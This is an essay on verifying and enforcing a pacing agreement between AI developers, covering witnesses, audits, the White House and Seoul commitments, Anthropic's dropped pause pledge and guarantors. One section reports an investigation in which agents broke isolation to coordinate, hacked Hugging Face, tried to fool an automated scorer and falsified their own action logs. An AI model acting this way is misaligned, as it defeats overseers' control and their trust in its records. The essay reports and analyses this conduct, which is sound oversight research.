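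In a footnote, Milgrom and colleagues cite the economist Michihiro Kandori's related finding that some groups can sustain honest trade even when traders know nothing about each other's past dealings, but that these arrangements are "brittle" and break down after minor disturbances. A and B could make their agreement less brittle by letting the accused developer answer the evidence before anyone resumes training. The delay would also help a guilty developer, so it should be short.

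### When B should believe the witness

*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd (2002)), a working paper later published as a journal article (Kydd (2003)), examines when a party to a dispute should believe an outsider's news about the other side. In 1982 Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, correctly warned Argentina's generals that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands, but they did not believe him. In 1999 a Russian envoy, Victor Chernomyrdin, helped persuade Slobodan Milosevic of Serbia to back down over Kosovo, and Russian sources said they had warned him to take a NATO ground attack seriously. Kydd's explanation is that Haig sympathised with Britain and would have given the same warning if Britain had been bluffing. Russia leaned towards Serbia, so it had little reason to exaggerate NATO's resolve.

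In his model, one side has to choose how much to demand without knowing how willing its opponent is to fight. A mediator has some information about this, though it may be wrong. If she says the opponent is weak, the first side will demand more, which raises the risk of war. A mediator who cares only about peace will therefore say the opponent is strong whatever she knows, and the first side learns nothing from her. A mediator who wants the first side to get good terms is more believable, because she would tell it if the opponent were weak. But if she is too partial, she will encourage large demands whatever she knows, and the first side should again ignore her.

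A witness to an AI agreement could have the peace-loving mediator's problem. Suppose it cares only about preventing a race and discovers that A has cheated. Reporting this would start the race, so the witness is tempted to say that all is well. B knows that the witness has this incentive, so a clean report should not reassure B much. One remedy would be for each developer to choose the inspector who works at the other.

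Kydd's later paper, *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006), makes that remedy look less promising. Its parties have to decide whether to trust each other, which is closer to A and B's position than a dispute over territory is. Kydd finds that, in a single round, a mediator who favours one side is ineffective, and so is one who wants only cooperation. The mediator has to care about the issue itself, take a moderate position on it and not be too averse to conflict. For A and B, this might be an organisation that cares about AI safety, favours neither company and would rather let the agreement fail than vouch for a false promise. An inspector who wanted B to win might invent a breach to give B an excuse to race.

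A witness can have other reasons to be honest. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, argue that democratic mediators risk more by deceiving people, because the press in a democracy is more likely to find out. An evaluator with a public reputation is in a similar position. Unlike Kydd's mediators, it may also be able to show its evidence. If B's own experts can repeat a test, B can worry less about the tester's motives.

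The witness also needs its own source of information. Kydd points out that if a mediator believes whatever the parties tell her, each party will lie to her just as it would lie to its opponent. An inspector who only passes on A's assurances gives B no more information than A could have given directly.

### What METR learned inside OpenAI

A witness to an AI safety agreement still has to take a good deal on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides audits of AI companies into four levels, according to how far the auditor relies on the company's word. The lowest is the best that current practice offers, and the top two are not yet feasible. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. A witness can therefore raise p today but cannot bring it close to 1. The paper also warns that an audit's findings can become misleading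 within days or weeks, so an annual visit would do little to reassure B about a training run that could start next month.

The best example so far of what an outsider can learn is an investigation of AI agents at OpenAI. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by the company, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. They reported the results in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

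They found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it, whereas earlier public accounts had said they were looking for answers to the test. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts, though every case it saw was a small experiment.

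It is hard to say how much of this the public would have learned without METR. OpenAI wrote its own report, which drew partly on METR's investigation, and METR did not see that report before publication. The clearest sign that METR made a difference is the evidence it obtained. For its first two visits, it worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied a much wider set, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR estimates that the agents in these transcripts produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. The first batch alone would have been a much poorer basis for judging how many agents took part.

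METR was also open about what it could not check:

- OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the two organisations agreed on seven questions. These left out how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned fixes would be effective.
- The investigators could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated, or search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had to ask for data.
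- They relied on OpenAI's statement that the transcripts were unredacted, although they noticed nothing to contradict it. They also could not rule out that agents had altered some records too skilfully for anyone to notice.
- There was far too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR caught it making mistakes and could not exclude the possibility that it had deliberately misled them.

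OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the text notes every removal that was important to the conclusions. METR took no payment, but it did accept free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its findings. This is still a mild version of the problem that Kydd describes, since a witness that hopes for another invitation has a reason to be gentle. Better terms of access could reduce the problem.

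The investigation has two gaps as a test of the case for witnesses. METR did not discover the incident. Hugging Face had shut the agents out more than two weeks before METR reached its agreement with OpenAI, so the episode shows how much an outsider can learn after an alarm, but very little about whether the outsider would have raised the alarm itself. METR was also not checking a promise between rivals. A fuller investigation, covering the causes in training and the likely success of the fixes, would have been slower. According to The Decoder, METR thinks it could take weeks or months. If a verdict on A took that long, B might start training before it arrived.

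### Whether anyone reacts

A report changes nothing unless someone acts on it. METR could not make OpenAI fix its training methods, and an inspector who catches A cheating cannot make A stop. A sceptic could say that in the calculation only B's threat to race deters A from cheating, and the witness just tells B whether A cheated.

But B makes the same threat when p is 0.1, and A cheats anyway. The threat works only when A thinks B will find out. Milgrom and colleagues make a similar point about their merchants, for whom neither the reputation system nor the judge would be effective alone. The people who react can do very little without a witness, though a witness cannot replace them.

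Some evidence suggests that a developer will take notice of what an outsider finds at a rival. When Amodei called for pacing in September, about two and a half weeks after METR published, he gave the Hugging Face incident as one of his two reasons. He linked to METR's investigation in describing the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective", and in the same essay he committed Anthropic to letting in embedded evaluators. Anthropic seems to have changed its conduct partly because of METR's findings. But Amodei may have reached the same view from the news alone, and his other reason, the growing speed of AI progress, had nothing to do with METR.

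B has good reason to carry out its threat to resume training once it knows that A is training, because waiting while A trains is B's worst outcome. The assumption that both then race forever is doubtful. After a while both would gain from a new agreement, and if A expects B to agree to one quickly, A has less to fear. With the original numbers and p = 0.4, the race must last at least five periods to deter A, though four is almost enough.

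The merchants avoided this problem by letting a cheat return to good standing once he paid what he owed. Similarly, A might have to pause while B caught up, and the witness would confirm the pause before B agreed to wait again. A breach would still set A back, but the race would not be permanent. A false alarm would also be less disastrous, since an innocent A could get the agreement back.

The hardest leader to keep honest is still one that does not much mind a race. B's reaction cannot restrain it, but other people's might if the witness reports to the public and not only to B. For example, a witness with p = 0.4 could not keep a leader with P = 2 honest. If exposure also drove away enough customers and recruits to lower P to 1.5, the threshold would fall to about 0.33 and the same witness would succeed. This depends on customers and recruits caring whether A kept its word and having a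 better alternative. If A has the best model by a wide margin, many may stay.

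## The case that a witness adds only legitimacy

Some people doubt that a witness changes what anyone does. In their view, a developer promises what it already meant to do, an outsider vouches for the promise, and the public worries less than it should. This can happen even if nobody lies and the witness's report is accurate.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action at a company that changes nothing. A witness could make that illusion more convincing, and legislators who think companies are already addressing a problem have less reason to pass a law.

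### Why an agreement can look better than it is

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations such as schools and hospitals adopt many of their offices and procedures because outsiders expect them. The approved structure makes it easier to get money and support, even if it doesn't help the work or even hinders it. Managers therefore keep the structure and let the work go on much as before, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They added that such organisations avoid close inspection or turn it into a ceremony, because a real inspection might expose the difference between the structure and the work.

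At developer A, decoupling might mean a safety committee that meets every month, keeps good minutes and never delays a model. A witness who checked only whether the committee met would truthfully report that it did.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described how auditing had spread through British public life. He argued that auditors often check an organisation's own system of controls instead of the work itself, and that organisations reshape themselves to give auditors something to check. People then take comfort from the audit but learn little from it, which is why Power wrote of "rituals of verification".

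An example from AI appears in Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, who scored the safety policies that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit. Anthropic had promised an outside review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had followed every step of its policy without asking whether the safeguards worked. (Anthropic has since promised a broader review.)

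George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states may keep most of their treaties because they choose ones that are easy to keep. They were replying to scholars who had concluded that punishment matters little, since states keep most treaties even when nobody punishes breaches. They defined the depth of an agreement as how far it makes the parties depart from what they would have done without it. States can keep a shallow agreement without enforcement, but a deeper one usually gives each side more to gain by cheating, so it needs a stronger deterrent.

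The calculation in the previous section can show both effects. If A promises only what it would do anyway, it gains nothing by breaking the promise, so T equals R, the lowest detection rate that keeps A honest falls to zero, and A keeps its word with or without a witness. If a deeper agreement raises R from 3 to 5 and T from 5 to 12, the threshold rises from 0.25 to about 0.44, and a witness with p = 0.4 is no longer good enough.

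### Whether the White House accord changed anything

Critics of the White House accord complained that all six signatories already had safety teams, outside evaluations and oversight by their boards. If so, the accord requires nothing new of them, and even perfect compliance would not show that the auditors had changed the signatories' behavior.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies before the accord, which allows a rough check. The scores are based on published policies, so a company may have been doing more than its score suggests.

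- Internal audit is the closest match to the accord's internal team. Anthropic scored 25%, Google DeepMind and xAI 10%, and OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia zero.
- On outside audits and reviews, Anthropic scored 75% and OpenAI 50%, but Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored only 10%.
- On a board committee for risk, OpenAI scored 90% and Anthropic 25%. The other four scored 10% or less.

The critics seem partly wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised some of what they signed, but most of the other signatories had put very little of it in writing.

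Still, a new committee is the kind of change Meyer and Rowan would expect a company to make most willingly, because it costs little, outsiders can see it, and it need not affect the work. The signatories gave up nothing on pace, which is what A and B want to agree about.

### How far companies kept their earlier promises

The White House did not set up a system to monitor the 2023 commitments, so Wang and colleagues checked from outside whether companies had kept them. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, each based on a passage from the original text. A company earned a point if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024 to show that it met an item. Two researchers independently scored all sixteen companies and agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team resolved their disagreements.

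The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple, which joined a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The averages for each commitment varied widely:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Test models for dangers, internally and externally | 35% |
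| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

Model weights are the numerical values a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The paper reports two different average scores for protecting weights because it gives Palantir zero in one place and full marks in another. Either way, at least ten of the sixteen companies scored zero.

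A zero means that Wang and colleagues found too little public evidence that a company kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, and may have good reasons to keep quiet about its security. The 92% average is inflated, because half the companies make no audio or image models and mostly passed by default. The other half averaged 84%.

Some of the results fit the argument of Downs and his co-authors. Every company reported what its models could do, which is also good advertising. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices matched the commitments better. But if all the promises had been easy, the overall average should have been much higher than 53%. Decoupling and secrecy may each explain some of the shortfall. The scores don't measure how much signing changed a company's behavior, so Wang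 and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to report this.

The easiest Seoul promise to check was that each company would publish a safety framework. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty companies that had signed by then had not published one, including all three from China.

Stelling and colleagues compared the twelve frameworks that did appear with practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks scored between 8% and 34%, with a median of 18%. Those practices are a demanding standard for a young industry, but a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every point would have scored only 54%.

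The frameworks' vague wording is a more serious problem. Most of the companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing, or would take them "as appropriate", so it is hard to tell what would count as a breach. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Little is known about what the companies do in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that outside assessments of compliance remain limited, partly because companies publish little and no standard audit exists.

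### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made one of the most demanding promises in the industry. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

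The main reason Anthropic gave, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one pauses while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

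When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons:

- Tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished.
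- Governments had acted slowly, and politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, that its highest security standard for model weights is not currently possible.

Holden Karnofsky defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including when competitors made no similar commitments. But he admitted that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself to the policy.

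Anthropic made a promise that might have required a large sacrifice, then withdrew it before having to make one. This is good evidence for the sceptics, because Anthropic changed the promise openly, so there was no secret breach for a witness to report.

Yet Anthropic's main reason is the commitment problem that a witness is supposed to ease. Some commitments in the new policy apply only when Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are following the same safety recommendations. A witness inside those companies could give it that confidence. The episode shows the weakness of a promise that one company makes alone, but A and B want to make a joint one.

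Anthropic also promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in certain circumstances, to have outside experts of its own choosing publicly review its reasoning. Outsiders may therefore learn more about the company's work, although it has promised less. They also have to keep track of its promises, since Anthropic issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May.

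### Who benefits from a weak promise

Several critics argued in 2026 that voluntary safety measures mainly serve the companies that propose them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, which attacks Amodei's plan for pacing, argues that new rules would burden newcomers more than established companies. This is plausible because a small developer could less easily afford an auditor's fee than Google could. The White House accord also raises the possibility of turning its measures into law, so its signatories may have written the first draft of rules that their future competitors would have to follow.

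The magazine compares Amodei's call for verification to railway cartels, saying that railways lobbied for published rates so that no member could secretly undercut the others. This comparison counts against the view that a witness adds only legitimacy, because a cartel has no use for monitoring that doesn't change behaviour. If outside checks can stop railways from cheating on prices, they might also stop A and B from cheating on safety.

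Karpf objects that the companies choose their own referees. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that the government requires those supervisors. He thinks evaluators invited by a company would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. The comparison is fair for the White House accord, under which each company hires its own auditor. It is a weaker argument against witnesses in general, because A and B could agree to let someone else choose theirs.

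Karpf also predicts that Anthropic will revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. What happened to the pause pledge makes that prediction hard to dismiss.

### The pope as a witness

A religious leader is the clearest example of a witness who offers only legitimacy, because he has no inspectors and can't withhold money or chips. PBS News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (2026) reports that AI executives have been seeking advice from leaders of various faiths, and the Vatican has been especially active.

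In February 2020 the Vatican, Microsoft, IBM and others signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics. It promoted an ethics of algorithms based on transparency and protecting privacy, according to Estado de Minas' *Deus e IA* (2026). Companies could probably endorse those principles without cancelling any products.

Pope Leo XIV, elected in May 2025, has made AI a central concern. The Catholic news site Aleteia reports that representatives of Meta, Google and Amazon visited him before he published *Magnifica Humanitas*, a letter of Church teaching on AI, in May 2026. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the launch. The pope said there that the Church and Anthropic would work together to "find the way for humanity", according to *Church, Anthropic to 'find the way for humanity' in AI age* in Financial Express.

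Some people in the Church worried about "pope washing", especially as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Paolo Carozza, a law professor, said Anthropic could now boast that even the pope was willing to talk to it, while Google and OpenAI had not been on the stage. His remarks appear in Antena 3's *De ce a stat fondatorul Anthropic alături de Papa Leon*, a Romanian account of a Guardian article. Carozza co-chairs the Oversight Board of Meta, a competitor, but he has a point, since Anthropic gained this benefit whether or not it kept any particular promise.

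Pope Leo criticised the concentration of technological power in a few companies, including Anthropic, before inviting Olah to speak. Hale (2026), in *NYT: Anthropic Nearly Walked Out on Pope Leo XIV's AI Encyclical*, relays a New York Times report that Olah had seen the encyclical in advance and proposed withdrawing because of what it said about machine consciousness. By Hale's account, the pope did not back down.

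The pope seems to think moral authority is not enough. On 30 October he told AI researchers that the most urgent challenge was to identify international institutions that could put ethical principles into practice, according to the Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026). Letters from Leo, a newsletter that supports him, quotes his call for "independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability".

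No one appears to have publicly proposed that the Holy See, the Church's central government, witness an agreement between AI developers. The idea has some precedent, since Pope John Paul II mediated a territorial dispute between Argentina and Chile that ended in a treaty in 1984. But a pope could not tell whether A had secretly started a training run, so his signature would leave p unchanged. The signature might make exposure more damaging for A, which would lower the value of P, but only if someone else discovered the breach.

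### What legitimacy can do

Defenders of witnesses can accept much of this and reply that legitimacy also changes behaviour, though more slowly. For example, an engineer who thinks a launch is reckless has a stronger case against it if the company has publicly promised not to make such launches. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic had promised to let staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and to protect them from retaliation. Anthropic also says the policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. This is the company's own account, but it describes a change in practice.

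A voluntary promise can also become law. Anthropic says its policy and similar ones helped shape rules in California, New York and the European Union. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. This is the best evidence that legitimacy can lead to enforceable rules. But the fine is small for a frontier developer, and it gives companies another reason to write vague promises.

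Withdrawing a promise can also be embarrassing. After Anthropic abandoned its pledge, even PC Gamer, a computer-games magazine, ran an article headlined *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry, gave his analysis, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the subtitle "A Matter of Trust". The embarrassment didn't stop Anthropic, but the company published a long explanation that critics could examine.

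Other companies have weakened their promises without explaining why. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that by August it had replaced this commitment with a statement that it "may" give outside experts unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind also loosened several of its commitments between versions. The researchers caution that the companies' internal practices may not have changed, but outsiders had no easy way to tell. A witness could have helped by keeping every version of a promise and publishing the differences.

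## The case that only a guarantor with leverage can help

Anthropic suffered little beyond some embarrassment when it withdrew its pledge to pause. A guarantor who could have cut off the company's chips, or kept a large deposit, would have made the decision much more damaging to the company. The main attraction of a guarantor with leverage is that it can restrain a developer that doesn't care who knows what it has done.

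Most of the evidence comes from civil wars, where some guarantors have sent armies.

### Civil wars with and without a guarantor

In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, the political scientist Barbara Walter (1997) asked why so few civil wars end in a negotiated peace. She found that enemies often agree on terms but can't trust each other to carry them out. Two states that make peace keep their armies and can still defend themselves if the other cheats, but the two sides in a civil war have to merge into one country with one army. Each becomes weaker as it complies, until it can neither enforce the deal nor survive an attack. Disarming in stages only postpones that moment, and Walter thinks many groups would refuse even a plan that was 95% safe. An outsider who protects both sides during the transition gives them a reason to take the risk.

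Walter tested this on 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. A settlement counted as successful if both sides had bargained over it, it left the opposition intact and it ended the war for at least five years. A guarantee was any explicit or implicit promise by an outside power to protect the two sides while they carried out the treaty. She called it weak if a leader had only made a public promise, moderate if at least 500 soldiers arrived beforehand, and strong if at least 10,000 did.

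| | Wars | Successful settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations with a guarantee | 6 | 6 |
| Negotiations without a guarantee | 11 | 2 |
| No serious negotiations | 24 | 0 |

Walter's main comparison is between six successes out of six wars with guarantees and two out of 35 without them. That exaggerates the difference, because 24 of the 35 wars had no deal to guarantee. Among the wars that did have a deal, the gap is still large, at six out of six against two out of eleven. If guarantees made no difference, the chance that all six guaranteed deals would be among the eight successes is about 1 in 440.

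The two exceptions were Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970. Walter points out that neither side in those wars had an organised army of its own that could launch a surprise attack, so disarmament was less dangerous.

Guarantors also had less to do when the treaty itself protected both sides. In Sudan in 1972, the Ethiopian emperor Haile Selassie gave the rebels little more than his word that they would be safe. But the treaty gave the south its own government and half the posts in the army's southern command. Lebanon's 1958 settlement was much vaguer, and 14,000 American troops backed it.

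### Whether guarantors choose the easier cases

Outside powers may offer guarantees mainly when they expect peace to last anyway. If so, a guarantee indicates that a deal is promising but doesn't cause it to hold.

Walter looked for signs of this in the negotiations. If guarantees were unimportant, the parties should have signed as soon as they had settled their other differences. In Zimbabwe in 1979, however, the rebels signed only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops and keep them in place until a new government took over. Their leader, Robert Mugabe, later called the troops "really vital".

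In Uganda, the government and the rebels agreed in 1985 to share power, but Britain and Canada declined to join the peacekeeping force and the agreement collapsed. Walter takes this as evidence that the guarantee mattered. But Britain and Canada may have stayed away because they expected the agreement to fail, which is what the objection predicts. The two explanations are hard to separate. In 2017 Dwyer wrote that there was still no systematic study of the process behind such guarantees.

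In her 2002 book, *Committing to Peace*, Walter checked whether guarantees tended to appear alongside other conditions that favour peace. She found surprisingly few such links. This is somewhat reassuring, but with so few wars, she could easily have missed a real link.

Walter's classification of the cases is also a problem. In Chad in 1979, three African countries promised a neutral force that didn't arrive on schedule, and the war resumed. Her definition of a guarantee covers any promise of protection, yet she must have counted Chad as a war without one, because every guaranteed settlement in her data succeeded. She also says in a footnote that she counted massive ground forces as a guarantee if they brought peace, which makes success part of the definition. Both strong guarantees were in Lebanon, in 1958 and 1976, and most historians say the war that she counts as ending in 1976 lasted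 until 1990.

A rough correction leaves out both Lebanese cases, as Walter did in the stricter list of wars in *Designing Transitions from Violent Civil War* (1997), and counts Chad as a failed guarantee. Guaranteed settlements then succeed in four of five cases, and the others in two of ten. Her finding still holds if "always" is changed to "usually", though the numbers are very small.

Later research supports the general pattern. *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (2020), a review that Walter co-wrote, concludes from many statistical studies that peacekeepers reduce violence, and that the more useful question now is how they do it. *Third-Party Pressure for Peace* (Pechenkina 2020) compares similar ceasefires between 1914 and 2001 that did and did not involve outside pressure. Military pressure was associated with longer peace and diplomatic pressure with breakdown,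 while economic pressure had no long-run effect.

That last result is discouraging for AI, where most of the available leverage is economic. But economic pressure usually came together with diplomatic sanctions, so its separate effect is hard to judge. Pressing two sides to stop fighting is also different from promising to punish whichever side breaks an agreement.

### Whether A and B need a guarantor as much as armies do

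Developers that agree to wait keep their chips, their staff and their existing models. If one cheats, the other can start training again. In this respect they are more like two states than two sides in a civil war, so by Walter's reasoning they need a guarantor less.

The comparison with civil war is closer if one secret training run could put A permanently ahead. B could then discover the breach but be unable to do anything about it, like a rebel group that has handed over its weapons. How much A and B need a guarantor therefore depends largely on how quickly a lead in AI can become irreversible, which nobody knows.

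A guarantor can also help with a leader that doesn't mind a race. In the earlier calculation, a leader whose payoff from racing (P) was 2.6 would break its promise even if it were certain to be caught after one period. Suppose a guarantor now makes A lose an amount F, once, when a breach comes to light. With the same symbols as before, A does at least as well by keeping its promise when

F ≥ (T − R)/(dp) − (R − P)/(1 − d)

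The first part is the extra gain from one period of cheating, divided by the discounted chance of being caught. The second part is what A already loses when the agreement collapses, which reduces the penalty the guarantor has to add. With T = 5, R = 3 and d = 0.8, the smallest sufficient penalties are:

| Developer | Without a witness (p = 0.1) | With a witness (p = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to its rival (P = 1) | 15 | None |
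| Leader that loses less from a race (P = 2) | 20 | 1.25 |
| Leader that hardly minds a race (P = 2.6) | 23 | 4.25 |

A earns 3 in each period by keeping the promise, so a penalty of 4.25 is about a period and a half of its normal returns. That would be enough to restrain the leader that no inspector could restrain alone. Without the inspector, the penalty would have to be more than five times as large. The numbers are invented, but in general the penalty must be larger when A is less likely to be caught. This counts against the strongest form of the argument, that a witness is useless and only the guarantor matters.

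The table also assumes that the guarantor always acts. If A thinks there is only a 50% chance that it will, every penalty has to double.

### Three treaties and their wording

On 19 April 1839, Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia guaranteed a treaty that made Belgium independent and permanently neutral, but they didn't specify what a guarantor had to do. When France and Prussia went to war in 1870, the British government was uneasy enough about the old promise to sign a new treaty with each of them. Britain promised each country that it would help defend Belgium if the other invaded, and neither France nor Prussia did.

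Germany, which had inherited Prussia's guarantee, invaded Belgium on 4 August 1914, and Britain declared war that day. Britain's response is the famous example of a guarantor keeping its word despite enormous losses. But six days earlier the British cabinet had decided that defending Belgium would be more a matter of policy than of legal obligation, and Britain had a strong interest in keeping the German navy away from the ports across the Channel.

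Luxembourg got a weaker promise in 1867, when the European powers placed its neutrality under their "collective guarantee". Within weeks the British foreign secretary, Lord Stanley, told Parliament that the powers were obliged to act together but that none had to act alone. On his reading the guarantee was almost worthless, because the likely invaders were guarantors and would never join in enforcing it. German troops entered Luxembourg on 2 August 1914. When the French ambassador asked what Britain would do, the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, referred him to the British reading of 1867.

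Britain therefore treated two guarantees against the same invader differently within three days. The wording of the Luxembourg guarantee gave Britain a way out that the Belgian one did not. But Belgium, unlike Luxembourg, also had a coastline, fought back and appealed for help.

Ukraine accepted an even weaker promise in the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, which offered it security assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States as it gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. The three promised to respect its borders, not to attack it, to consult if questions arose about these commitments, and to go to the UN Security Council if Ukraine faced aggression involving nuclear weapons. American negotiators insisted on the English word "assurances" because "guarantees" would have suggested a duty to fight.

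Ukraine gave up nuclear weapons it could not easily get back in exchange for the Budapest Memorandum, which committed Britain and the United States to very little. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Britain and the United States sent weapons and imposed sanctions, but the memorandum required neither. Russia could also veto any action by the Security Council.

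A and B could avoid some of these mistakes in their own agreement. Suppose three cloud companies guarantee it. If their duty is collective, the company that earns the most from A can block any response by refusing to take part. It would be better for each company to promise separately to suspend A's computing within, say, ten days of a report from a named inspector. Carter's memorandum with Israel, by contrast, let the guarantor take whatever measures it thought appropriate, which could mean none.

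### Why the guarantor would act

A guarantor has a commitment problem of its own. It promises to punish a breach because the threat may prevent one. Once a developer has cheated, the threat has failed, and carrying it out would only hurt the guarantor. The developer knows this in advance and may cheat anyway, betting that the guarantor will find an excuse not to punish it.

Walter sets three conditions for believing a guarantor's promise. The guarantor must have its own interest in keeping the promise, such as an investment or an alliance. It must be strong enough to punish either side, and it must show its resolve in a way that is hard to fake, such as stationing troops where an attack would hit them. The British soldiers in Zimbabwe were too few to win a war, but killing them would have brought Britain into the fighting.

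She also found that a guarantor doesn't have to be neutral. White Rhodesians, a small minority, thought Britain favoured them, and this seems to have made them more willing to accept majority rule. This suggests that a guarantor who leans towards B, the weaker developer, may be better than a neutral one. A guarantor who favoured A would be much worse, because A could already look after itself.

For a company, the nearest equivalent to putting troops at risk is paying money in advance. If A has paid a deposit to a third party, the guarantor only has to refuse to return it, and doesn't need the courage to take anything from A.

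### Who could guarantee an agreement between A and B

Published proposals already give possible roles to governments and shared auditors. The roles suggested below for suppliers, sureties and customers are hypothetical.

The American government has the most leverage. It can withhold contracts and export licences for chips, and with a new law it could withhold permission to release a model. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines how far OpenAI would have the government use this leverage. In a blueprint published in June 2026, OpenAI proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, test every frontier model before release. Under this proposal, the centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed that the government be able to block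 or reverse the deployment of a model that failed.

Only Anthropic's version would give the government a guarantor's leverage. But it applies to deployment, whereas A and B want to limit training. If A could use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, a ban on selling it would not remove A's main reason to cheat.

The government also seems unlikely to act. It wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones, and it may come to depend on A's models for its own work. It would probably favour A if A were the leading American developer. If B were Chinese, it would have no reason to trust the government.

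Chip and cloud suppliers could act faster. A cloud company can switch off rented computers in a day, but a chipmaker can only withhold future deliveries, so A would keep the chips it already has. Both kinds of supplier earn more when developers race. Nvidia would have to turn away one of its biggest customers. It also signed the White House accord, so it has its own safety promises for others to check. Google designs its own chips, which gives Nvidia less power over it. The large cloud companies have other conflicts of interest. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic, and Google is a frontier developer itself. A supplier would tend to favour the developer it had invested in. Suppliers that agreed to cut off the same customer could also face trouble under competition law.

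A forfeitable bond deals better with the guarantor's reluctance. Builders often provide one through a surety, a company that pays the client if the builder fails to finish the job and then recovers the money from the builder. An ordinary insurer would be less suitable, because it would absorb A's loss and so weaken the deterrent. A surety has no particular reason to prefer A to B, but it would charge a poorer developer more or refuse to cover it. Losing a bond of the same size would also hurt B more than A. To deter both equally, each company's bond would have to increase with its wealth and with what it could gain by cheating.

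The parties would need to decide who gets the money. If one developer were paid when another breached, it would have a reason to make false accusations, so a charity or public fund would be a safer recipient. The surety would also rely on someone else to establish that a breach had occurred. And if a court considered the underlying pact illegal, it might refuse to enforce the bond.

Large customers could write into their contracts with both developers a right to cancel if that developer broke the agreement. Banks and government departments spend enough for this to matter. But customers would mostly favour whoever had the best product, and cheating might give one developer a better model, which would make its customers less willing to leave just when they were meant to. Each customer would also bear the full cost of switching while everyone else shared the benefit.

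### A shared auditor with the power to keep everyone paused

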